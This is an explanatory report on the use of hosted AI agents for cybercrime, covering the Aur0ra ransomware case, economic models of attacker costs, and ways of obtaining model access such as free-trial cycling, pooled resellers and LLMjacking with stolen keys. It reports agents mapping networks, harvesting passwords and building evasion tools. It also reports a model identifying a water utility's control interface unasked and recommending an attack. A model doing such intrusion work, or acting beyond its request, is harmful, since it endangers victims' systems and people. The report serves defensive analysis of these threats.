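# Cheap hosted AI agents as infrastructure for cybercrime

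## What hosted agents are and how cybercrime became a trade in services

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a human directing each one. In a hosted agent, the model runs on a provider's computers, and customers reach it over the internet and pay by subscription or by use. Companies sell hosted agents for ordinary work such as programming, but criminals also buy them.

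One such customer is the group behind Aur0ra, a strain of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment). *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes an investigation of the group by the security company Sophos. According to that investigation, the group gave agents in Cursor, a commercial coding assistant, working logins to victims' networks, along with targets and objectives. The agents mapped the networks, searched shared folders and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little supervision.

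### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file or log in to a computer. Software called an agent framework gives it those abilities. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces agent frameworks for coding to two developments. Developers trained models to output function calls, which are short structured lines naming an action such as "read this file". They also wrote software that adds relevant files to each request, finds function calls in the model's output, and carries them out.

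An agent is the model and that software running in a loop. The user states a goal, and the framework sends it to the model along with a description of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, the framework executes it and sends back the result, and the model uses that result to produce the next call. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the user stops it. When a call produces an error, the agent receives the error message as its next input and can try something else, whereas an ordinary script fails on a folder or an error its programmer did not foresee.

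Criminal use follows the same pattern. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has published case studies of operations it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In the data thefts that its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes, operators typically gave the model a general goal, such as using a stolen login. The model then examined the environment, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and repeated these steps until the job was done. Very often the operator may not have understood the victim's systems at all. Larger frameworks also store memory and split up tasks. In one espionage operation, a lead agent divided the work among many subagents running in parallel, and the framework saved target lists and stolen passwords so that a later session could continue where an earlier one had stopped.

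The customer rents inference, the running of a trained model to get output, so each turn of the agent's loop passes through the provider. The tools usually run elsewhere, on the customer's own machine or on a server rented from another company. The provider therefore sees the goal, the model's replies and the tool results that the customer sends back, but nothing else that the tools do. Anthropic says, for example, that it can watch covert propaganda campaigns while their operators are building them but loses sight of them once they go live.

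A provider may also know what a customer is doing without knowing who the customer is. Software usually connects to a hosted model with an API key, a secret string that identifies which account to bill. If a thief uses a stolen key, the provider sees the activity as the key owner's. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without a provider.

### Specialists who sell to one another

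Cybercriminals have long rented capabilities from one another. According to Hughes and colleagues, offenders in the 1980s and early 1990s were few and fairly skilled, and they built their own tools. Some began selling these tools, but buyers found them hard to use, so a second market grew up in helping people configure them. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to keep the tools and sell their use with help included, a model known as cybercrime as a service. Different groups break into companies and sell the logins, rent out botnets (networks of infected computers), sell phishing kits (ready-made imitations of login pages), and launder the proceeds.

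In 2015 Thomas, Huang and colleagues, in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, described the result as a loose federation of specialists. They distinguished profit centres, which take money from victims, from support centres, which sell the profit centres what they need. In their example, a spammer advertises imitation handbags on Twitter using fake accounts bought from a merchant. The merchant has already paid for proxies (relay machines that disguise where traffic comes from), workers to solve the CAPTCHA puzzles meant to keep bots out, and phone numbers that can receive verification messages. Other suppliers provide the web address and hosting. A sales organisation takes the order, charges the card, arranges delivery from the manufacturer and pays the spammer a commission.

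A scam of this kind might involve a dozen parties, none of whom needs to understand the others' work. The prices that Thomas and colleagues collected are now out of date, but they give a rough idea of what these services cost: $1 to $2 for a thousand solved CAPTCHAs, $100 to $180 for access to a thousand infected computers in the United States or Britain, and $1,500 for a year's use of a kit that infected people's computers through their web browsers.

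The last link is cash-out, in which offenders turn stolen data, access or payments into money they can spend. It often depends on money mules, people who receive goods or transfers and pass them on. Many mules are reportedly victims themselves, recruited through advertisements for work-from-home jobs.

All of these services need tedious upkeep. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues held eleven interview sessions with people who ran "booters", which flood a website or home connection with traffic for a fee, and compared the interviews with posts from criminal forums and chat channels. A booter's customers need no technical skill, but its provider spends the day replacing servers that hosting companies have shut down, answering complaints and moving money between payment accounts. One provider said he had lost all motivation after almost a year and left. Many small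 booters avoid some of this work by reselling the capacity of larger ones; another interviewee drew 70 per cent of his attack power from other sites.

Collier and colleagues add that these groups had mostly failed to automate the routine work because they lacked the skill. Agents are therefore likely to matter in that work, and perhaps more likely to matter there than in the clever parts of hacking. Hughes and colleagues similarly name administration, cash-out and customer management as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses.

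Buyers also have to put the services together. Hilt and McArdle, of the security company Trend Micro, compare the underground to a menu from which offenders pick services to combine by hand. They expect agents to take over this work. Trend Micro sells defences, and the forecast is based on demonstration systems that the company built itself.

### The stages of an attack

An intrusion for profit usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information about people, organisations or systems. The attacker then gains initial access, often with a stolen login, and uses passwords found on one machine to reach others, until they reach an administrator's account that controls much of the network. They may create new logins to keep their access after a password reset, and they copy out valuable data. They then extort the victim or sell what they have taken, and cash out the proceeds.

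Anthropic found roughly this sequence among suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. The affiliates had added a step near the beginning, in which they tested stolen logins and graded them for resale value.

The Aur0ra agents worked in the middle of the attack sequence. In some networks they gained control of the domain, the central system that governs a company's accounts and computers, and the group later named three of those victims on its leak site. Sources differ slightly on how the attacks began. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) reports that Cursor helped the hackers break in to a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms. Sophos, however, found that people kept control of breaking in and deploying the ransomware, and Infosecurity Magazine's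 *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* likewise reports that the attackers gave the agent credentials or an existing route into the victim. Sophos's narrower account of the agents' role is better supported, and it fits Anthropic's wider set of cases, in which people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning the findings into money.

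### Three arrangements

Offenders rent agents in three main ways, which differ in how much the offender has to build and in whom the provider sees.

The Aur0ra group misused an ordinary subscription product. The framework and model came ready to use, so the attackers only had to supply access and instructions. Such a product can involve two companies, since the maker of the assistant may pass requests on to a model developer. Cursor has its own model, and the group also used Cursor to access models from Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot.

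Other offenders rent only the model. They run an offensive framework, which is software built to attack or test computer systems, on a server they control, and it calls a hosted model with an API key. PentAGI is a public example, and Anthropic found several operations that used such public frameworks or derivatives of them. One Russian-speaking extortionist used a similar open-source platform against companies' live web applications, where its agents tested for weaknesses and exploited them without human supervision. This arrangement gives the offender more control but takes more work to set up. The model provider sees a stream of requests under an API key, which may be stolen.

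In the third arrangement, a seller puts a criminal brand on a service that passes customers' requests to somebody else's model. *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026), a report by the security vendor ThreatDown, traced the infrastructure behind some of the most active malicious AI tools. The tools had pricing pages, login buttons and checkouts like any software company's, and they ran on models rented from well-known providers. Such a provider deals with the seller's account and has no direct relationship with the seller's customers.

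### What "commoditized" requires

*Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) calls a service a commodity when its offers are interchangeable, sellers compete, and buyers can replace technical knowledge with "knowing what to buy". This definition is stricter than the one writers on cybercrime often use, in which a commoditized service is simply one that someone is selling. For agents, the stricter definition requires a standard product, a low price, easy substitution and no need for expertise.

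Claims about this trade have gone beyond the evidence before, so it is worth being strict about them. Thomas and colleagues showed that almost everything was for sale but left open how widely criminals bought it. Van Wegberg and colleagues then examined 44,000 listings and more than 564,000 transactions on eight anonymous markets between 2011 and 2017. They found listings for most parts of the criminal chain, though usually in a narrow range and in modest volume. By a lower-bound estimate, sales between criminal businesses came to a little over $8 million for the whole period, and the three best-selling kinds of cash-out listing accounted for almost $5 million of that. The markets were well suited to one-off purchases but poorly suited to subscriptions, so the figures probably miss some of the trade that most resembles renting an agent.

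An ordinary subscription is a standard product, and an offender pays the same price as any programmer. Inference on a stolen key costs the thief even less. Public attack frameworks are free to download, but this is limited evidence that they are a commodity, because free tools can still be hard to use. When the banking malware Zeus leaked, according to Collier and colleagues, many people who got it for free could not operate it, and others made money configuring it for them. Criminal-branded services look the most like a finished product but are the hardest to trust. Anthropic describes an illicit reseller whose customers thought they were buying cheap access to Claude; the seller sent their requests to a different model and stole their account credentials.

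Offenders can easily substitute one model for another, up to a point. The Aur0ra operators began almost exclusively with Anthropic's models and later added others, with no sign that the change stopped them. Sophos thinks the shift may reflect a move from building tools to conducting intrusions, which would mean the operators chose models by task. Offenders clearly have preferences when it comes to the most advanced models. The Russian-speaking extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, all without success.

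The sources disagree about whether AI reduces the expertise that cybercrime requires. Anthropic says sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and its cases include a lone political hacker who broke into at least 14 organisations. Hughes and colleagues, using a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts, found that AI tools mostly helped people who were already skilled. Beginners gained little because ready-made scripts already did what they wanted.

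The two accounts cover different people. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical misuse. Hughes and colleagues studied the everyday cybercrime underground and left out organised crime groups and states. Their paper, from March 2026, also predates many of the intrusions that Anthropic and Sophos describe.

The Aur0ra instructions suggest that operators had some expertise of their own but also relied on the agent's. Sometimes an operator only asked the agent what rights a user account had. At other times the operator specified which exploitation tool to use, or told the agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and find a quieter method, which shows knowledge of how defenders notice intruders. ThreatDown's case of an attacker with no background in industrial control systems shows both how an agent can help and the limits of that help. Claude identified the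 control interface of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, without being asked to, and recommended an attack, which failed.

The subscription agent therefore meets the first two conditions and most of the third. An intrusion takes less skill with it, but still some. A booter customer, by contrast, needs only a target and a means of payment. Hughes and colleagues use the phrase "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box" for an agent product that would offer whole criminal businesses on similar terms, which they treat as the upper limit of what AI might do to the trade. The Aur0ra group did not have such a complete product, since it still had to get into each network and launch the ransomware itself.

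## How cheap agents change a criminal's costs and returns

Much of the economic theory of online crime comes from Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, two Microsoft researchers who wrote before language models could do an attacker's work. They assume that criminals who want money have to take in more than they spend. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) adds that the average gain has to cover failed attacks as well as successful ones, and that the costs include finding victims and turning access into money. Agents make some of this work much cheaper. How much more criminals can steal depends on which costs fall and on what else holds them back.

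### A formula for criminal profit

For a single campaign:

Profit = N(p·v − c) − F

Here N is the number of targets the offender tries, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and v is what the offender keeps from one success after money mules and other helpers take their share. The cost of trying one target is c, which the offender pays whether or not the attempt succeeds. F is the fixed cost of tools, accounts and servers.

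An attempt brings in p·v on average, so a target is worth trying when p·v is greater than c, or equivalently when v is greater than the break-even value, c/p. Fixed costs do not affect that choice, but they help determine whether the whole campaign makes money.

The offender is also limited by how many successes they can cash out. If that number is K in a given period, they gain nothing by producing more, so N·p ≤ K.

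Suppose, for illustration, that researching and approaching one target costs $20 by hand and $0.40 with an agent. Either way, 1 per cent of attempts succeed and each success is worth $1,000.

Attacking a $1,000 target by hand brings in $10 on average and costs $20. At a 1% success rate, a target must be worth $2,000 ($20 divided by 0.01) for a manual attempt to break even. With the agent, an attempt costs $0.40, so the same target yields an average profit of $9.60 and the break-even value falls to $40. Targets worth between $40 and $2,000, which were unprofitable to attack by hand, become profitable on average.

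If there are also fixed costs of $5,000 a month, the offender covers them after 521 attempts, and 100,000 attempts would produce 1,000 successes and a profit of $955,000.

That assumes the offender can collect from all 1,000 victims. If they can cash out only 20 successes a month, 2,000 attempts are enough, and the monthly profit is $14,200. Running all 100,000 attempts would cost $40,000 and bring in the same $20,000, and the campaign would lose $25,000.

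Once the offender reaches the cash-out limit, further cuts in the cost of agents hardly help. Another tenfold cut, to $0.04 per target, saves $720 a month. One extra cash-out adds $960, which is $1,000 in takings less $40 for the hundred attempts needed to find another victim. The offender would therefore pay up to $960 for it on top of the usual commission. If cash-out services are scarce, their suppliers can take much of what the offender saved by using agents.

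The limit on cashing out also affects whom the offender attacks. A $50 target is above the break-even value, but an offender who can cash out only 20 victims would prefer ones worth $1,000 each. Small targets become likely victims only if the offender can cash out many victims or cannot tell beforehand who has money.

### What agents do to each cost

Inference is only one part of c. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says falling inference costs are changing the economics for both attackers and defenders, and that users now have to decide where an expensive frontier model is justified and where a cheaper open-weight one will do. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also sees attackers' costs falling, and attributes this largely to widely available attack frameworks combined with cheap open models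 or illegal resellers. An offender who uses a stolen key or trial credits may pay nothing for inference.

As inference gets cheaper, other costs matter more. Suppose $0.30 of the $0.40 pays for inference and the other $0.10 for things like proxies and phone numbers. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, c falls to $0.13 and the break-even value to $13. A further tenfold fall only lowers the break-even value to $10.30. If a person paid $15 an hour also spends a minute checking each target, that adds $0.25 to c, and the break-even value stays above $35 however cheap the model gets. This matters because people in Anthropic's cases still did much of the choosing and reviewing.

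Agents can also lower fixed costs. Allodi and co-authors modelled attackers who face a large initial cost for each exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Their model predicts that mass attackers will be slow to develop exploits for new flaws, mostly choose flaws that are easy to attack, and tend to use only one flaw per software version. Data on real mass attacks supported these predictions. If agents make exploits cheaper to develop, attackers have less reason to be selective.

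In one example of cheaper development, Sophos found an attacker using about a dozen agents to write and test tools for evading security software. The agents produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques, finishing in days work that would otherwise have taken weeks. The evidence did not fully support the near-universal success reported in the agents' documentation, but the attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data.

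Sophos also reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry within 24 hours of someone publishing demonstration code. One would expect such speed if exploits were getting cheaper to build, but it does not by itself show that the attackers used AI. Bans, by contrast, raise fixed costs because the offender has to replace lost accounts.

### When victims differ in value

So far every target has been worth the same. The table below shows four imaginary groups of 100,000 people, each with an average value of $1,000 per person to the offender. In the first group everyone is worth exactly $1,000. In the others, most people are worth less than the average and a few are worth far more, and the inequality grows with each row. (Values in these three groups follow lognormal distributions, and their natural logarithms have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3.) The chance of success is 1 per cent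 in every group.

| Value of the middle person | Worth trying at $20 each | Worth trying at $0.40 each | Share of the group's total value held by the new targets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100% |
| $607 | 11,600 | 99,700 | 58% |
| $135 | 8,900 | 72,900 | 25% |
| $11 | 4,200 | 33,500 | 10% |

In the most unequal group, the cheap agent makes about 29,000 more targets worth attacking, but together they hold only a tenth of the value because the richest people were already worth attacking by hand. In the second group, the new targets hold more than half of the value, so a cheaper attack increases what offenders could take by much more.

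This assumes that the offender can tell how much each target is worth. If they can't, they have to judge each group by its average of $1,000, and the result is the same for all four groups as for the first. Nobody is worth attacking at a cost of $20, and everybody is at $0.40.

### Why most people escaped harm

Many people neglect basic precautions, and most of them come to no harm in a given year, although security engineers traditionally assume that a determined attacker will find a defender's weakest point. Herley and Florêncio explain the lack of harm by the attacker's costs.

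Part of the explanation is that there are too few attackers to target everyone individually. With two billion internet users, even two million attackers would each have a thousand people to attack. Only what Herley calls scalable attacks, such as spam and viruses, can reach everyone, because doubling the number of targets adds little to their cost. A targeted attack requires work on each person, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of targets.

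*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares mass and targeted attacks using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour on each person, at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people for the same $2,800. To match the spammer, the targeted attacker has to earn about 900,000 times as much per person. Better success rates alone are unlikely to close that gap, since in one experiment personalised messages worked only 4.5 times as well as generic ones. The targeted attacker therefore needs a few people to hold most of the value, and must be able to identify them.

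An agent costing $0.40 per target would reach 7,000 people for $2,800. That is 18 times as many as the manual attacker reaches, but the spammer still reaches 50,000 times as many as the agent. At this price, agents let offenders run many more targeted attacks but do not make it worthwhile to tailor every spam email. In Herley's example, tailoring would be profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email. Using a model only to rewrite a sentence or two costs much less than running a full agent, so light tailoring may become affordable first.

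In a case from Anthropic, a Russian-speaking extortionist who wanted an unreleased Claude model found a route that worked against one AI company, then tried it on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, adapting it slightly for each. Each additional target still took some work, but not much.

The other part of the explanation is that attackers have to find the right people, so an attack that works on one person can lose money when tried on a large population. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), also by Florêncio and Herley, gives the example of guessing a password from the name of someone's dog. Knowing the name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

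Herley later quantified this difficulty. If 1 person in 10,000 would yield $1,000 and the rest nothing, an offender who spends $20 per attempt needs one success in 50 to break even. The offender therefore needs a visible sign, such as an occupation or address, that is about 200 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites breast cancer screening, in which a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it.

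At $0.40 per attempt, a criminal needs only one success in 2,500 to break even, and the sign used to pick targets only has to be four times as common among good targets as among other people. Many rough guesses about who has money might be good enough. Agents therefore weaken the cost of choosing and researching targets more than any of Herley and Florêncio's other reasons why most people escape harm.

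Cheap attempts also make it easier to start with little money. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) gives the example of an attacker with $10,000 who spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand tries. This attacker has about a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At $0.40 per attempt, the same budget pays for 25,000 tries, which yield about 25 victims on average, and the risk of finding none is negligible.

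### Turning doubters away

In the same paper, Herley asks why so many scammers still use a story that people recognise as a scam. On one website that collects such emails, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the promised fortune and another 34 per cent named other West African countries. His answer is that the emails cost almost nothing to send, but the conversations that follow take hours. If someone replies, corresponds for a while and then becomes suspicious, the scammer has wasted that time. An absurd story puts such people off at the start and leaves the scammer with the most gullible.

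If an agent handles the conversation, the scammer has less reason to turn people away. In one of Herley's examples, 1 per cent of people are viable victims and each victim brings in nine times the cost of an attempt. The scammer earns most by pursuing 34 per cent of the viable people and 1.3 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, this yields 340 victims and about 1,300 wasted conversations.

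If conversations become eleven times cheaper and the gain per victim stays the same, the best strategy on Herley's curve is to pursue 81.8 per cent of the viable people and 18.2 per cent of the others. The scammer would then have 818 victims and about 18,000 wasted conversations. A more believable story would suit this strategy because it attracts more people from both groups. Many more people would talk to a scammer, including people who would never pay.

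Scams show signs of becoming more polished, but this does not yet confirm this prediction. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*, reports that the security company ReliaQuest found attackers using AI to remove the typing errors and awkward phrasing that used to give phishing away. But language models write fluently by default, so better grammar does not show that scammers have changed whom they want to attract.

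Cheaper conversation also weakens one of the defences Herley proposed, which was to add decoys that look like promising victims but waste the attacker's effort. A decoy that used to take up a scammer's afternoon might cost an agent's owner only a few cents. For the same effect, defenders would need many more decoys, or decoys that waste something scarcer than conversation.

### The cash-out limit

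Stealing a bank password is easier than stealing the money. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, studied theft from American consumers. The law limits these consumers' liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50, and banks generally refund the whole loss. If customers could easily make transfers that nobody could trace or reverse, they could send money to themselves, report a theft and claim a refund. Banks therefore have to make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

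Thieves get around this by using money mules. In the paper's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 through a service such as Western Union. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule cannot reverse the second payment and so loses $8,100, the same amount the thief gained.

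A money mule usually lasts for only one or two transfers, while software can steal passwords by the thousand. Researchers who watched a single botnet for ten days found 8,310 banking passwords, a rate of about 300,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, using a year's worth would require about 300,000 mules. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) also identifies mule recruitment, not password theft, as the bottleneck.

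The prices of stolen accounts fit this explanation. One seller asked $500 for logins to accounts with a face value of $10 million. Nobody would sell so cheaply if the accounts were easy to empty. But these are only asking prices, and some sellers may have had nothing to sell.

Agents that only steal more passwords do little to relieve this shortage. In an investment scam that Sophos investigated, a cast of online characters, each apparently played by a different person, persuaded a British victim over several months to hand over hundreds of thousands of pounds. Agents could plausibly take over much of that conversation, but the scammers also needed a person in the right country to collect cash. When the victim worried about keeping almost £20,000 at home, they had a courier pick it up within 24 hours.

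Florêncio and Herley limited the bank-account argument to American consumers, and their figures are too old to show how scarce mules are today. The argument also applies less directly when victims send the money themselves, as in extortion and many scams. For an extortion group, K depends more on how many victims will pay and how many negotiations it can handle.

Agents may help attackers persuade victims to pay. In a recent ransomware case, Sophos strongly suspected that the attackers had used AI to write a detailed report on the stolen data and its legal risks, which they used to press the victim to pay. If such reports persuade more victims, they raise p, the chance that an attack ends in payment. Agents may also let a small group handle more negotiations at once.

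Some offenders are also automating how they get accounts. The extortionist who attacked the AI companies used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, get them through identity checks and store them for later operations. These accounts could relay stolen money, although Anthropic does not say they did. Offenders can therefore raise the limit on how much they can cash out, but it probably rises more slowly than the number of attacks they can afford.

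One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have also earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 by reporting security flaws to two of the companies it had broken into and extorted.

### Phishing as a depleted commons

Cheaper attacks also attract competitors. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to fishing in open waters, because no phisher can keep others from targeting the same people. Each theft leaves less money to steal and makes the victim more careful. Beyond a certain point, more phishing reduces the total amount stolen, but new phishers keep joining until the average phisher earns no more than they could elsewhere.

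Lower costs can reduce offenders' total takings. Suppose that each offender takes $10,000 a month, minus $100 for every offender in the trade. If taking part costs $2,000 a month in expenses and lost wages, people will join until there are 80 offenders, each taking $2,000, for a total of $160,000. If automation halves that cost, the number of offenders rises to 90, each taking $1,000, and the total falls to $90,000. The first offenders to automate do well until the others catch up.

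If the trade was expensive to begin with, a fall in cost raises the total taken instead. At a cost of $8,000 a month there are only 20 offenders, who also take $160,000 in total. If the cost falls to $5,000, another 30 join and the total rises to $250,000. Whether the total rises or falls depends on how heavily offenders are already exploiting the pool.

Herley and Florêncio argued that phishing was already overcrowded, citing an estimate that 66 per cent of people had received phishing emails. They put total American losses at about $61 million a year, assuming that 0.37 per cent of 165 million internet users typed a password into a phishing site each year, that half of these had their accounts compromised, and that each victim lost $200. Another study had counted 113,000 participants in an underground market, and dividing the losses among them gave about $540 each. Herley told Dark Reading's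 *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* that phishing paid like other low-skill work.

They warned that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more. It depends heavily on the $200 figure, the median loss in a survey whose average was $886. They used the median because a few people who exaggerate can inflate an average. If some victims did lose very large sums, the true total was higher.

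The argument probably still holds for mass phishing once offenders use agents, since they have been exploiting that pool of victims for decades. It is much less convincing for tailored attacks on small businesses and ordinary people, who were never worth the expense. Few offenders have attacked them this way, so cheaper attacks could increase the total stolen for some time before competition reduces it.

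If criminals earned less, they would not necessarily do less harm, because victims have to repair the damage even from attacks that earn the offender little. Herley and Florêncio thought that the loss of trust in email and online commerce mattered more than the money stolen.

### More victims or lower returns

Anthropic expects cheap agents to bring more attacks on smaller targets. Its September 2026 assessment is that autonomy reduces the skill and labour each campaign needs but leaves potential payoffs "largely unchanged". This makes "previously marginal targets viable" and encourages offenders to run more operations with less human attention to each. In the formula, c falls while v stays about the same, as in the worked example. ReliaQuest similarly found that AI helped attackers do more with less effort but did not fundamentally change how they break in.

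In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, affecting organisations in several sectors. This supports the expectation that attacks would increase, but it does not show whether criminals are making more money, because Herley and Florêncio's model predicts more attacks when costs fall even if total takings are shrinking.

Under the same model, much of the money may go to suppliers. Herley and Florêncio thought experienced phishers often did better by selling services to newcomers, who had heard stories of easy money and overestimated what they would earn. People who sell AI tools to criminals could profit in the same way, whether or not their customers do. Part of the saving from AI may also come at the expense of other criminal suppliers, since Sophos found forum users worrying that AI would reduce demand for malware development and scripting.

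There is little direct evidence yet on whether attackers are moving to smaller targets. A 2025 paper suggested that cheaper bug-finding would push attackers towards less popular software. In *Failure got cheap*, a post on a personal blog, lucavauda looked for this shift in exploit prices and found that Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, still offers up to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone. Prices like this show that the hardest targets remain expensive to attack, but they provide little evidence about small companies with old software, where agents should make the most difference.

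Defenders can respond by reducing p, the success rate. To make a $1,000 target unprofitable in the worked example, they would have to cut it from 1 per cent to below 0.04 per cent, a 25-fold reduction. Organisations with good basic security may be able to achieve this. According to Martin, the NCSC says that ordinary good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that current attack frameworks are noisy enough on a network to be easy to detect, although later ones may be quieter.

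Organisations without those basics are worse off than before, because some of them were safe only while nobody found it worthwhile to look. The NCSC's examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected programming interface, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but an attacker can now find in minutes.

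## How offenders obtain model access: free trials, pooled accounts, stolen keys and resellers

Some offenders use an ordinary subscription, as the Aur0ra group did, but a subscription costs money, leaves a payment record and stops working when the provider bans the account. Others open fake accounts to collect free credit, steal access from paying customers, or buy from a reseller who has done one of these things. An attacker who finds a forgotten API key to an AI service, for example, can use the service for the next intrusion at the key owner's expense.

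### Free credit

Providers offer free tiers to attract customers, often as a trial period or a sum of credit. Anyone who can open many accounts can claim these offers repeatedly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes trial abuse and account cycling, which are used together. In trial abuse, people take introductory offers they are not entitled to. In account cycling, they keep opening accounts so that a new one is ready when the last runs out of credit or the provider closes it. Software handles the whole sign-up, including the CAPTCHA and the confirmation code sent by text message. One group tried to use a public script that signs up for premium accounts and immediately cancels them.

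Google's two named examples are espionage groups linked to China, although it says that criminals also seek large-scale, anonymous access to commercial models. *Free tokens for sale*, by the login company Okta, describes a commercial service called Poison Claude that Okta investigated in the summer of 2026. The service's website said its prices were low because it acquired accounts with a $100 welcome credit from Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, and pooled them. It passed each customer's request to one of these accounts and charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. Okta thinks the accounts probably came from fake registrations. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 customers, 872 of them active.

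Resellers also sell credit from larger offers. Google gives AI startups up to $350,000 in credit, and Anthropic gives them between $25,000 and $100,000. Another reseller, Ecomagent, said it could undercut official prices because of startup credit. Applying for this credit takes more work than filling in a sign-up form, but a single $350,000 grant resold at a tenth of the official price would bring in $35,000.

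### When a fake account pays for itself

Abuse is profitable as long as the credit on an account is worth more to the offender than the account costs to create. Part of that cost is a phone number that can receive the confirmation code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the price of these codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The sellers run "farms" of SIM cards and rent out the numbers one code at a time.

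The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. It also reports that the researchers' attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large seller and over 90 per cent with another. The table applies those two success rates to four countries, assuming the buyer pays for failed attempts too.

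| Country | Price of one code | Cost per working account at 90% success | Cost per working account at 21% success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Britain | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.48 |
| United States | $0.26 | $0.29 | $1.24 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3.60 | $15.43 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $5.48 | $23.48 |

The index lists prices for codes used on social media, shopping sites and other services, so these figures only suggest what an AI account might cost. An offender also needs an email address, a connection that does not look like a bot's and, for some services, a payment card.

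A reseller who charges 5 per cent of the official price still earns $5 from a $100 credit, four to seventeen times the cost of the American phone verification. With Japanese numbers and the worse seller, the same reseller would lose money even at 15 per cent. An attacker who uses the credit themselves, and would otherwise have paid full price, saves the whole $100.

The reseller also needs the account to stay open. If the provider closes it after the customer has used a tenth of the credit, the reseller's $5 falls to 50 cents, which still covers an American verification at $0.29 but not one at $1.24.

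Providers can make abuse less profitable by offering less credit, making accounts harder to open or closing bad ones sooner. Offering less credit can be quite effective against resellers. A reseller who spends $1.24 on each account and sells the credit at a tenth of the official price breaks even on a credit of $12.40, so they would lose money on a $10 trial. The smaller credit would do little to discourage an offender who wants it for personal use. People who mined cryptocurrency on free cloud accounts faced a similar calculation.

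A pooled service uses up accounts quickly. If each of Poison Claude's active customers used $200 worth of tokens a month at official prices, the service would need 1,744 new accounts every month. (Tokens are the word fragments by which providers measure use.) The phone codes for those accounts would cost about $2,160 at $1.24 each, while sales at a tenth of the official price would bring in $17,440.

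Sign-up records show attempts on a comparable scale. Okta counted more than 105,000 automated attempts, from only 251 internet addresses, to register with one AI video company that offered free trials. Okta's technical post dates the attempts to the three years up to July 2026, but its shorter account, *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), puts them within one month. That is about 100 attempts a day if they took place over three years, or about 3,500 a day if they took place within one month.

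Okta, which sells passkey systems, recommends that providers require a passkey, a login secret tied to a device, and says it has not seen one used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But fraudsters have little reason to automate passkeys while most services accept verification by text message.

### LLMjacking from 2024 to 2026

Offenders who steal access don't have to keep opening new accounts, and a company's account can have a far higher spending limit than a free trial. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, coined the word LLMjacking for running AI models at a victim's expense through stolen keys or cloud accounts. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described the first case Sysdig found. Attackers broke into a server through a known flaw in its web software, took the owner's cloud credentials and used a script to check what they could reach at ten AI services. The script established which models the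 credentials opened, how much use the account allowed and whether the owner was recording activity, all without running any real queries.

The script also referred to an open-source relay program, which can put many stolen accounts behind one address without revealing the keys to its users. This suggested to Sysdig that the attackers meant to sell access.

Brucato calculated that, in the worst case, such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. In this hypothetical case, the thief uses the full allowance of 500,000 tokens a minute around the clock in four regions, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens (500 × $0.016 × 1,440 × 4 = $46,080).

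Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate of the possible daily cost to over $100,000 because newer models were more expensive. Sysdig also recorded more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's model service, 61,000 of them within three hours on one day in July. Attackers had begun to switch on models that the account's owner had never enabled and to turn off the logs of their prompts.

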